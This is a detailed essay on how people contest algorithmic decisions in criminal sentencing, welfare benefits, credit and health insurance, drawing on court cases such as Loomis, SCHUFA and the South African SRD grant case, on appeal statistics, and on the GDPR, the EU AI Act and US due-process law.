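Prosecutors linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to trying to flee from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included COMPAS charts that rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned the rating, refused probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

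Loomis argued that secrecy prevented him from checking the score's accuracy. He also objected that the score rested on data about groups and took his sex into account. The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check his questionnaire answers and his public criminal record, that using sex made the predictions more accurate, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence.

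Checking the answers would reveal a wrong fact, such as a conviction that belongs to somebody else, but not a fault like OxRec's, which gave the wrong result even when all 13 answers were right. Loomis would have needed the weights, or at least an independent recalculation, to rule out such a fault.

The court limited the use of COMPAS. Judges may consider the score when they look for low-risk offenders to keep out of prison, assess whether someone can live safely under supervision, or set the conditions of supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it can't be the deciding factor in whether supervision is safe. They must also give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. In practice, the permitted and prohibited uses are hard to separate. A judge who takes a high score as one reason to think supervision would be unsafe has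 moved closer to imposing a prison sentence, even if she never cites the score as a reason for prison.

The court also required a written warning with any pre-sentence report that contains a COMPAS score. It has five parts:

- The company has relied on trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
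- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- Its makers designed it for decisions by prison and probation authorities, not for sentencing.

These are sound reasons for caution, but a judge can't use them to work out whether a particular score is too high, too low or about right. The cautions about secrecy and local validation would not have applied to OxRec, whose weights were public and whose developers had tested it on Dutch data, yet its scores were wrong. A judge who discounts every score a little also doesn't help a defendant whose score is badly wrong, and may give too little weight to accurate scores.

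### One answer in Glenn Rodríguez's file

Glenn Rodríguez was a prisoner in New York with a strong record of rehabilitation. In 2016 the parole board refused to release him, and his high COMPAS score counted against him. Rodríguez went through the questionnaire used to produce the score and found what he considered a wrong answer to a question about his conduct in prison.

He could see the answers and the result, which the Wisconsin court thought sufficient for Loomis, and he found a mistake that a stranger might have missed. But he couldn't show the board how much the mistake mattered, because he didn't know how much weight that answer carried. If the weight was small, correcting the answer would have left him in the same category. He left prison in 2017, after a further hearing.

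With OxRec, a person who disputes an answer can look up its weight. Rodríguez didn't strictly need the weights, though. Someone at the company or the prison could have changed the disputed answer, run the questionnaire again and given him both scores. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend this kind of what-if access, which would have revealed very little about the formula. The two scores would not have settled whether the original answer was wrong, because that answer was an official's judgement of his behaviour, which is harder to disprove than a date of birth.

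### Guessing at a secret formula

Rudin, Wang and Coker tried to reconstruct part of COMPAS from public data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. They looked at the lowest scores at each age, which should belong to people with almost no other factors raising their scores and so mostly reflect the effect of age. COMPAS's developer described the formula as a weighted sum in which age has a fixed weight, so the lowest scores should form a straight line when plotted against age. Instead, they fell steeply with age among young defendants and more slowly among older ones.

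That curve affects a well-known accusation of racism. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants got higher COMPAS scores than white defendants, even after adjusting for age, criminal record and other factors. An analyst who adjusts for age has to assume how the score depends on it, and a wrong assumption can produce a racial difference that isn't in the formula.

Suppose a secret formula uses only age and gives 10 points at 20, 4 points at 40 and 2 points at 60. A critic who assumes a straight line from 10 to 2 will expect 6 points at 40. If most of the 40-year-olds in the data are white, white defendants will seem to get two points fewer than their age explains. The critic will conclude that the formula favours them, although it does not use race.

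Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimate of the effect of age from COMPAS scores and tested whether race helped to predict the remainder. Race didn't seem to help once they took criminal history into account. They concluded that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history. Their reconstruction is partly guesswork because they lacked most of the questionnaire answers.

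ProPublica also found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black people as higher-risk, compared with 23.5% of white people. These figures are counts of results, so the finding holds whatever formula produced the scores. Rudin and colleagues showed that a simple model based only on age is about as unequal by this measure, which suggests a possible source of the inequality but does not reduce it.

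They also found people with long criminal records and low scores. The low scores could result from errors in the data, or COMPAS may give little weight to some kinds of criminal history. If the formula were public, a few minutes' calculation would show which explanation was correct.

Equivant, the company behind COMPAS (formerly Northpointe), objected that critics had misunderstood the tool, and it rejects the "black box" description. It says most of the 137 questions assess needs, such as housing, and play no part in the risk scores. It has spoken of only six inputs to the risk model, but some of those inputs are scores built from several questions, so the model can use more than six answers. A table in Rudin and colleagues' paper implies that about 28 answers go into the general score. Equivant could end the argument by publishing the weights, but it has not done so.

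### How many questionnaires contain a mistake

The number of answers matters because people enter them by hand. Suppose that each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong and that mistakes are independent, so that one wrong answer makes another no more likely. The chance that all n answers are right is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times, which gives:

chance of at least one mistake = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Answers | Chance of at least one mistake |
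|---|---|
| 13, as in OxRec | 12% |
| 28, as the paper's table implies for the general COMPAS score | 25% |
| 137, the whole COMPAS questionnaire | 75% |

Three in four questionnaires would therefore contain a mistake, but given the company's objection, only one in four would contain a mistake that could affect the general risk score. The other mistakes could still matter when officials use the questionnaire to decide what help someone needs.

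The 1% error rate is an assumption, and real mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If a clerk opens the criminal record of someone with the same name, several answers will be wrong at once. Suppose the 28 answers come in seven groups of four, and each group has a 1% chance of being entirely wrong. The average number of wrong answers per person stays the same, but the chance of at least one falls from 25% to about 7%. Fewer people are affected, but each has at least four wrong answers, which are more likely to change the score than one.

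Even the 7% figure doesn't measure how many risk categories are wrong. Some mistakes raise the score and others lower it, and a mistake in an answer with a small weight may not change the category. A Dutch defendant can look up which answers have small weights, but an American defendant rated by COMPAS has to ask the company that makes it.

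## What court records show about contesting a decision

The company behind COMPAS can refuse to give a defendant its formula. But in a lawsuit, a judge can order the other side to hand over documents, data and software and to answer questions under oath. This process, called discovery in the United States, has exposed faults that nobody could have found from a decision letter.

### Home-care hours in Arkansas and Idaho

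Arkansas pays for carers who help disabled people at home with washing, dressing and eating. Until 2016, a nurse assessed each person and used judgement to set the hours of care. After that, the nurse entered answers to a long questionnaire, and software sorted the person into one of a fixed set of groups, each with its own number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had received 56 hours a week. The software gave her 32, although her condition had not improved.

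Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represents people who can't afford a lawyer, heard from many clients whose hours had fallen in the same way, and took the state to court. The litigation gave its lawyers the rules that sorted people into groups, and it brought out two mistakes in the software, which an outside company had set up. The company had used a version of the rules that ignored problems related to diabetes. It had also coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. (The assessor who answered "none" to a question about an amputee's foot problems was working in Arkansas too.)

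A better letter would not have revealed either mistake. An accurate summary of the method might even have misled people, because the software did not follow that method. The Dutch probation service's software had the same problem.

The judge barred Arkansas from using the system in 2018 because the agency had not properly told the public about the new method before adopting it. The ban would last until the agency had done so. In principle, the state could have given proper notice and kept the same faulty software, but it switched to another assessment system.

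Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget for their care. Around 2011 many of these budgets fell sharply, and the state's letters gave the new amounts without showing how it had calculated them. When people asked, the state replied that the formula was a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued in 2012, and the federal court made the state disclose the formula, which was in a spreadsheet. The state had derived it from records of past cases, after throwing out about two-thirds of them because the data contained so many errors. A formula fitted to the remaining third could easily be wrong for people unlike those in the remaining records.

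In 2016 the court held that the budgets were unreliable enough to be arbitrary, and so violated the constitutional right to due process. It ordered the state to correct the formula and test it regularly. Unlike the Arkansas ruling, this one was based on the quality of the calculation, but it came four years after the lawsuit began.

Kevin De Liban represented the Arkansas clients. *Humans in the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) lists ruined credit, lost independence, worse health and preventable deaths as consequences of such systems. People who need help with eating can be harmed while they wait four years for a ruling.

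### Which faults lawsuits uncover

In *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, Gules-Guctas analysed 71 American court dockets about disability, unemployment and food assistance. She traces the systems' departures from the law to flawed data, bad design choices and inherent limits. Idaho's discarded records illustrate flawed data, and Arkansas's fixed groups show the limits of sorting people into categories. In Dana's case, a namesake's wages would be flawed data, the averaging of her earnings a bad design choice, and the statistics about cafés an inherent limit.

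Gules-Guctas's earlier study, *Naming And Blaming Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2023), explains why such errors are hard to identify before anyone sues. It drew on interviews, court opinions, expert reports and sworn testimony. Claimants received no explanation or didn't understand the one they received. Questioning the software at a fair hearing, the American term for an appeal within the benefits system, was futile. A hearing officer who sees only the software's result can confirm that the agency followed it, but not that the result is right.

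Gules-Guctas also found that claimants judged an automated decision by their earlier experience and saw it as an anomaly. Dobbs could compare her new allowance with years of 56-hour weeks. Someone with the same disability who first applied in 2016 and got 32 hours would have had no such reason for suspicion, though the same fault could have affected both. Court records may therefore contain more complaints about cuts than about benefits that were too low from the start.

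### Stewart's 168 disputes

In *Beyond Explanation*, Matthew Stewart collected 168 disputes from 2012 to 2025 about algorithmic decisions in jobs, housing, health care, policing, benefits, credit and online platforms. He distinguishes five ways an attempt to contest a decision can fail. The examples from Dana's case are invented.

| Failure | How it could happen to Dana |
|---|---|
| Opacity | Her letter mentions only "inconsistencies" |
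| Explanation without evidence | The letter says the tax office recorded higher earnings, but the agency won't show her the record |
| Evidence without a forum | She sees a stranger's wages in the record, but no one has the job of hearing her complaint |
| Forum without standards | An appeals officer hears her, but no rule says what she has to prove |
| Standards without remedies | The officer agrees with her, and the agency leaves the wages on her file |

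Stewart thinks research and regulation concentrate on opacity, but the main obstacle in 126 of his 168 cases was lack of access to evidence. Most of the people in those cases eventually obtained some evidence. He compared outcomes, counting as a success any judgment for the person affected, court order, official finding against the organisation, or settlement of at least $50,000.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Unresolved | Success rate among resolved cases |
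|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

All six disputes that failed with full access were lawsuits against online platforms. Stewart attributes these failures to an American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. All twenty resolved benefits disputes with full or partial access succeeded, including the Arkansas and Idaho cases.

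Stewart says the gap between 93% with any access and 9% without almost certainly reflects which cases reach a court. Lawyers turn away clients whose claims they can't prove, people may drop a case when the evidence shows nothing wrong, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a case already looks strong. He argues that access matters whatever its effect on the result, because a fair hearing requires it.

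The 9% figure is also less reliable than it looks. Stewart's list of cases contains 13 failures without access instead of 10, and he discusses three of the 13 as cases that failed despite access. One person did all the coding, and the rule for borderline cases favours the result. Plaintiffs counted as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and as having none if their claim remained general. The weakness of a case could therefore put it in the "none" row.

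Some of the failures had little to do with evidence. Courts never heard three disputes between drivers and Uber or Lyft because the drivers' contracts required private arbitration, and a regulator took no action on two complaints. The successes include political and commercial outcomes that gave the people affected nothing directly, such as a $78 million award to the state of Indiana against IBM, its contractor for automating welfare. A separate challenge to the same automation, listed among the cases without access, failed.

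Stewart's central claim is that an explanation isn't enough to contest a decision without access to the evidence. In his data, people with access succeeded 94% of the time both when the organisation had given them a detailed explanation and when it had given them none. All four people who had a detailed explanation but no access lost. Four cases can't establish much, but the reasoning is good. A person who learns that her risk score was 0.73 can't tell from that number whether the facts and calculation behind it were correct.

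Yet an explanation can be enough for someone who already has the evidence. If Dana's letter said the software had counted a move within the past twelve months, she could produce a lease from fourteen months ago. Stewart's claim is strongest when the agency holds all the evidence, as in Arkansas.

Stewart would let people change the inputs and see how the system responds, with up to 50 queries for each decision. Huang and Grote proposed something similar but didn't suggest a number. Fifty queries would let Dana test each item in her score, but not every combination of ten forbidden factors, which would take 1,023 queries. To prevent gaming, Stewart would deny direct access in fraud detection. A licensed representative would run the tests for someone accused of fraud, so Dana would need to find one.

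### South Africa's grant for people without an income

South African campaigners won a ruling against automated checks by challenging the published rules instead of the code. The government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the pandemic. It pays R370 a month (about $23) to adults under 60 who have almost no income, and about eight million people receive it. Regulations from April 2022 required people to apply online. Software then checked each application against government databases and the applicant's bank account, and if the results differed, the bank check overrode the database check.

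Suppose an applicant, Thandi, earns nothing. Her brother sends R700 to her account so she can pay their mother's clinic bill. The income limit is R624 a month, and the check of her bank account counts money coming in without establishing what it was for, so the software treats her as having too much income. She appeals online, but the regulations bar her from submitting evidence that wasn't in her application, so she can't send the clinic's receipt. The appeal body looks at the same information that produced the refusal.

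The Institute for Economic Justice (IEJ), a research organisation, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants brought the case with lawyers from the Socio-Economic Rights Institute. According to the IEJ, 79 grant applicants supported it with sworn statements. Some described refusals caused by database errors or by money wrongly counted as income. Even if nobody inspects the software, such statements can show that a kind of error occurs, but not how often.

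The campaigners therefore also cited a research group's estimate that the checks falsely rejected 35% of eligible people, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. It implied that almost all rejections might have been wrong. However, the estimate dates from October 2021, so it describes an earlier version of the checks. It also depends on an assumption about how many people had lost or changed jobs since the databases were last updated.

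Figures in the case show that approved applications fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when the new rules came in. Total applications fell by about the same proportion, from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, so the share approved stayed at about 69%. The legal scholar Gaffley attributes the fall in approvals to the updated digital process. Millions of people had stopped applying, perhaps because they couldn't use the online form or because the government had lowered the income limit at the same time, from R595 to R350. The government later raised the limit to R624 to settle another lawsuit.

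The National Treasury defended the bank check as the most reliable proof of income available for a grant this large. It said the grant could cost up to R60 billion more a year if officials ignored loans and gifts. It also said appeals could correct wrongful refusals, but the government's lawyers conceded that the appeal process was too narrow and should admit new evidence.

In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled for the campaigners in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025). The court accepted that public money needs safeguards against fraud, but held that they must be reasonable and must not deliberately exclude people entitled to the grant. Gaffley reports that the court struck down the regulations authorising the automated bank and database checks. The court also ordered the government to accept applications in person and to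 raise both the grant and the income limit over time.

The government appealed, which in South Africa normally suspends an order, so applicants have yet to benefit from the ruling. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the campaigners told the Supreme Court of Appeal that the databases had a 33% error rate and that 99% of appeals by grant applicants failed (Roberts, 2026). GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that judges asked whether the online system unfairly shut out people without phones or digital skills.

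The government warned the judges that complying could cost up to R139 billion a year, about four times the grant's budget for 2024/25. Correcting wrongful refusals would make up only part of that. The government has estimated that 18.3 million people are poor enough to qualify, and paying R370 a month to the ten million who don't receive the grant would cost about R46 billion. Much of the rest presumably comes from the order to raise the grant and the income limit. The judges reserved their decision, and the Department of Social Development has since told members of parliament that it can't finalise its policy on permanent income support until they rule, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*.

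### What the share of successful appeals measures

An appeal body that can't look at new evidence will confirm most mistakes, so an agency can't conclude that its decisions are almost always right because 99% of appeals fail. Appeals over American health insurance often succeed, and that result is just as easy to misinterpret.

Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans that the American government pays to cover older and disabled people. Nearly all require prior authorization, meaning the insurer must approve certain treatments beforehand. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests that year, 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that they reconsidered.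 The figures include refusals by both people and software, which insurers don't have to report separately.

The 80.7% covers only refusals that were appealed, so it doesn't show what share of all refusals were wrong. The complaint in *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, a class action over software that predicts how long patients need care after leaving hospital, alleges a 90% error rate because more than 90% of appealed refusals were reversed. But it also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. On those numbers, successful appeals account for fewer than one refusal in 500.

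In KFF's figures, insurers reversed about 380,000 of their refusals, or 9.3%. About 3.6 million refusals were never appealed, and the share of those that were wrong is unknown. The next table is based on the assumption that every successful appeal corrected a mistake and every failed one upheld a correct refusal.

| Share of unappealed refusals that were wrong | Wrong refusals that nobody appealed | Share of all refusals that were wrong |
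|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 9% |
| 10% | 360,000 | 18% |
| 40% | 1.5 million | 45% |
| 80.7% | 2.9 million | 81% |

The 80.7% success rate would apply to all refusals only if people appealed without regard to their chances. They probably don't, since a doctor is more likely to spend time on an appeal she expects to win. But the figures give some reason to doubt that the unappealed refusals were mostly right. The share of refusals appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, and the success rate stayed above 80% throughout. If people had been appealing all the strong cases in 2019, the additional appeals should have been weaker and the success rate should have fallen. Unless the refusals changed, many people with good cases were not appealing in 2019, and many may still not be.

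The table's assumptions are questionable too. KFF points out that an insurer may reverse a refusal because the first request lacked a document. Such a refusal may have been correct on the information available, though the patient still waited for treatment. A reversal can also be partial, for instance if the insurer approves a few more therapy sessions but not all those requested. Because the insurer decides these appeals, a failed appeal doesn't show that the refusal was right.

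Among insurers, appeal success rates range from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs, 28.7% of such appeals succeeded in 2022. The lower rate doesn't show that its refusals are more accurate, because traditional Medicare requires authorization for a much narrower set of services and uses a different appeal process. As with Dana's fraud check, only reviewing a random sample of refusals would reveal the error rate.

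### People who contest on someone else's behalf

Few refusals lead to an appeal, partly because appealing takes time, confidence and knowledge of the procedure. For *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (2024), Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues spoke to 44 people about how applicants deal with refusals. Some were applying for land deeds near Chennai in India, and others for public housing or rent vouchers near Boston. The rest were officials, lawyers, case managers and charity workers. None of the decisions involved an algorithm, so the difficulties the study describes would remain even if every system were easy to understand.

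One woman near Boston, an immigrant from El Salvador, won her appeal after the housing authority refused her priority status. When the researchers asked why it had refused her, she still didn't know. The explanation was useful because her case manager understood it and could guide her through the appeal. She had also been reluctant to appeal because she felt grateful to be in the country and didn't want to cause trouble, and no explanation of the decision would have changed that.

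The case managers also prevented refusals. One noticed that housing staff were asking for information that the state's rules didn't require and that an applicant without immigration papers might have been unable to provide. Applicants generally had ten days to answer letters from the housing authority, a deadline that someone without a stable address can easily miss. Michigan's automated fraud system also gave claimants ten days.

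The applicants near Chennai belonged to the Irula, an indigenous community. They lost wages whenever they travelled to a government office, and officials sometimes said they had never received an application. Women told the researchers that they couldn't speak to officials as confidently as educated people could. Local charity workers went with them, followed up on applications and helped families write joint letters. People still had reason to fear retaliation. In one village, residents said a local leader had moved them down the list for housing because they hadn't supported him in an election.

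The Boston applicants were more afraid to appeal, while those near Chennai were willing to appeal as a group. The study is too small to show how common either attitude is, but it suggests that an agency should not treat a claimant's silence as agreement, let alone as an admission of fraud.

Stewart's figures support this. Government agencies had at least some access to evidence in all 34 of their resolved cases, and public-interest groups, unions and academics had it in 51 of 55. Private lawyers and people representing themselves had it in 23 of 32. Well-funded organisations may choose stronger cases, but they can also afford experts and years of argument over disclosure. The National Health Law Program (NHeLP), which works on health care for poor Americans, has helped set up a network of advocates who fight benefit cuts made by algorithms, so that a lawyer in one state can learn from a case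 in another. NHeLP's *Fairness in Automated Decision-Making Systems* describes the network.

The need for a lawyer also affects which errors end up in court records. Legal Aid of Arkansas could justify a long lawsuit because one fault had reduced the hours of hundreds of people. If Dana lost a few months of her supplement because a namesake's wages were recorded as hers, an expert's fee could exceed the money she could recover, and nobody else would benefit from the correction. Court records are therefore likely to over-represent faulty rules and code that affect many people, and to under-represent wrong facts about one person. Small errors and errors in the claimant's favour will seldom appear. Stewart's search could also have missed confidential arbitrations and appeals within agencies, where a dispute over a single wrong record would normally end.

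## Legal rights to reasons, records and review

A lawsuit can force an agency to hand over its files, but few people who lose a small benefit can afford one. If Dana writes to the agency instead, what she can demand depends on where she lives. In the European Union and Britain, it also depends on whether an official took a real part in the decision, because the strongest legal rights there apply to decisions that software makes alone.

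Suppose the agency treats its points table as confidential. Dana knows that the agency has stopped her supplement and found "inconsistencies", and she knows how much it wants her to repay.

### Two articles of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of the data an organisation holds about them. This right applies whether or not any decision is automated, so it is Dana's simplest way to find a namesake's wages on her file. Article 16 then lets her demand a correction.

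For automated decisions, Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the expected consequences. Article 22 bars an organisation from letting software alone make a decision with legal or similarly serious effects unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and protects the person's rights, or the person has explicitly consented.

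A bank would usually rely on the contract or on consent. It must then let the applicant ask for a human to intervene, give her side, and contest the decision. A welfare agency would normally need a law. National law can also restrict the right of access, for example to protect social security funds or other people's rights, but only as far as necessary and proportionate.

### When a score counts as a decision

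SCHUFA, a German company, sells credit scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after getting negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA sent her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

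If that argument had succeeded, OQ could not have got the reasons from anyone, because the lender that owed her an explanation didn't know them and SCHUFA, which did, would have had no duty to explain. The Court of Justice of the EU prevented this in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023) by holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The Court relied on a German court's finding that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

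The company that calculates such a score must therefore give the explanation, and it may calculate the score only under one of the three exceptions. The ruling also matters for welfare agencies that rely on an authorising law, because the Court held that such a law must give people at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and challenge the decision. The law must also require the organisation to minimise errors and correct inaccurate data.

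### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading case on what an explanation must contain began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as unable to pay. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment, and the agency challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret.

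The agency lost the case in 2019. Until then, it had told CK only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which seemed inconsistent with the refusal. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the final judgment, decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had sent CK nothing further.

CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert listed CK's personal data, the formula, the value CK got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data produce the same value. The expert said the agency should also list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the information.

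The Vienna court then referred the case to the Court of Justice of the EU, which ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because most people could not follow either. But complexity doesn't excuse an organisation from explaining its system. If the agency used a different result from the one it sent CK, it must explain the difference.

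The reasoning about formulas suits people reading alone better than people with expert help. Idaho's spreadsheet would have meant little to most people whose care budgets fell, but their lawyers needed it. Under the Austrian ruling, a claimant's expert has no general right to the formula. The distinction hardly matters in Dana's case, because the four-line table is shorter and clearer than most descriptions of it would be.

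The words "actually applied" help against faults like the one in OxRec. A summary of the published formula would not have met this standard, because the Dutch software calculated something else. But a claimant could hardly have known the summary was wrong. The Vienna court had asked whether people must be able to check the explanation they get. The Court of Justice confirmed that CK could check her personal data, but it didn't adopt the expert's list, which would have let her check the calculation too.

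The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation and has the same weakness, because the agency can pick a variation that reveals no mistake. The ruling doesn't settle how many variations an organisation has to mention.

### When an official formally decides

| Arrangement | Does Article 22 apply? |
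|---|---|
| Software stops the supplement by itself | Yes |
| A company calculates the score, and the agency's officials almost always follow it | Yes, to the company's score |
| The agency calculates the score, and its own official decides | Unclear |

Dana's case is the third. The agency can argue that SCHUFA concerned a score passed to another organisation, and that a different ruling would have left nobody able to explain the score. In Dana's case, a single agency holds all the information, and an official made the decision.

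I think Dana has the better argument. The Court treated the score as the decision because the score largely determined what happened next, and it warned that organisations could otherwise evade Article 22 by calling the score mere preparation. That reasoning applies whether or not the official works for the same organisation. Hamburg's data protection commissioner took a similar view on the day of the ruling, comparing AI systems that prepare decisions to credit agencies, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*.

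But she would have to show how closely officials follow the score, and the agency holds those figures. If officials stop payment in 97% of cases marked "high", their behaviour would look similar to that of the German banks. Dutch probation officers' final judgements matched OxRec in 78% of cases, and the Court set no threshold for deciding whether that is enough.

An agency can therefore weaken Dana's rights by adding an official who has the power to disagree but not the time. If that official had checked her payslips, losing the right to an explanation of the software would matter much less. The legal answer should depend on what the official saw and did, which is another reason to record how long reviews take and how often they change the result.

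Even if Article 22 doesn't apply, Dana keeps her right to a copy of her data. The score of 80 and the label "high" are also data about her, and the Court of Justice noted that information an organisation generates itself can count as personal data. National administrative law usually gives her a right to reasons and an appeal, but the reasons may cover only the alleged discrepancy in her earnings and not how the software chose her.

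### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 fills part of this gap. Article 86, reproduced in Prighter's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, covers decisions that an organisation makes "on the basis of" a high-risk AI system's output, even if an official makes the final decision. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Annex III of the Act lists deciding who gets essential public benefits and reclaiming them as high-risk uses.

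BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the Austrian ruling should guide how organisations apply Article 86. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, wants the explanation to include the specific data used and how they led to the result. An agency might instead read the phrase "main elements" in Article 86 as allowing a few general sentences. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

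The Act's right to an explanation probably wouldn't help Dana, because her score may not count as AI. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes those that only carry out rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging would fall outside the Act for the same reason. If the agency replaced the points table with a learned model, Dana would gain that right, though the system would be harder for her to understand.

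The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. The classification rules and main duties for Annex III systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The amendments, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, do not postpone Article 86, which is in another chapter. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that duties the amendments don't address keep their original dates.

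So Article 86 appears to have applied since August 2026, but it covers high-risk systems, and the Act's rules defining that category don't take effect until the end of 2027. An agency could argue that no system is legally high-risk before then. A claimant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

If a high-risk system was in use before the new date, the Act applies to its operators only once they significantly change its design. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a bank could apparently keep an old credit model outside Article 86 for as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

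### Proposed changes to the GDPR

Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR have not changed so far, though the European Commission proposed a revision in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that under the revision Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would also have made it easier to justify automation as necessary for a contract, which would have affected Dana's bank more than her welfare agency.

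Member states then dropped the change to Article 22 from a draft of their first compromise, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. They agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists no change to Article 22 among the position's main points. Talks can start only when the European Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

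Member states do support a change that would let an organisation treat a request for data as excessive if it can show "an abusive intention". Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) gives the example of someone who sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. A single request from Dana would not fit that description, but an advice centre that sends the same letter for hundreds of clients might have to explain why it does so.

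### Notice and a hearing in the United States

The US Constitution bars the government from depriving people of property without "due process of law", and the Supreme Court treats a welfare benefit as property once a person is legally entitled to it. Taking away that property triggers the protection however the government made the decision, so an official's signature doesn't reduce it.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City residents challenged the city's practice of stopping welfare payments before holding a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled that the hearing must come first, since an eligible person might have nothing to live on in the meantime. The agency must give notice with reasons. The recipient may speak, present evidence, question opposing witnesses and bring a lawyer, though the state need not pay for one. An impartial person must then base the decision on the evidence presented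 and explain it.

Dana's letter would very probably fail this test, because she can't prepare an answer to "inconsistencies". The agency also stopped paying her before it heard her case. The Court repeated an older principle that when the government's case depends on facts, it must disclose its evidence so that the person can show it is untrue. This principle would cover the tax record with the stranger's wages.

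Six years later the Court became more flexible. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefit without a prior hearing, and *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) set out three things for judges to weigh:

- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to cause a mistake, and how much another safeguard would help
- what that safeguard would cost the government, in money and in other ways

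Eldridge lost. The Court reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need, and that the decisions rested largely on medical reports, which are easier to judge on paper. It also noted that recipients could see the agency's evidence and respond in writing before payments stopped. Dana could do neither, so the case supports her agency less than its outcome suggests.

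The earlier example of 100,000 claims shows how the test might apply to an unexplained score. The software flagged 6,500 people, of whom 4,900 were honest. Suppose the agency plans to stop payments to everyone flagged, and that listing the items behind each score and enclosing the records would let one in five of the honest people clear themselves first. That would prevent 980 wrongful stops and add a few pages to each of 6,500 letters. The agency would reply that the list also helps cheats, and a judge might order it to disclose the items but not the points. *Mathews* provides no common unit for weighing these interests, so two judges could reasonably disagree.

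The 4,900 might not be available as evidence either. In *Mathews* the two sides offered success rates for appeals ranging from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions they counted. The Court thought such figures were rarely a satisfactory measure of fairness. They have the same problem as the figures on Medicare appeals, because people choose which decisions to contest.

In 2017, a federal court in Texas considered a due process claim by teachers in Houston, whose school district could dismiss them partly on scores from a private company's software. The software estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, but its calculations were secret and the teachers could not recalculate their scores. The judge let the claim go to trial, but thought the remedy was to stop basing dismissals on secret scores rather than to make the company publish its method. The district settled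 later that year. The judge's remedy puts the burden of secrecy on the body that chose a secret product, whereas in *State v. Loomis* the defendant bore it.

These rights have limits. The Supreme Court has never settled whether first-time applicants for a benefit have the same protection, although most lower courts think they do. The agency may also prove its case at the hearing from tax records, without mentioning the score. Dana could then clear her name but would not learn why the software picked her.

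Due process also doesn't bind private companies. But federal credit rules require a lender to give specific reasons for a refusal, and failing to reach a qualifying score doesn't count as a specific reason. An American bank may therefore have to explain its score to Dana more clearly than a German bank that buys its scores from someone else.

### British law since February 2026

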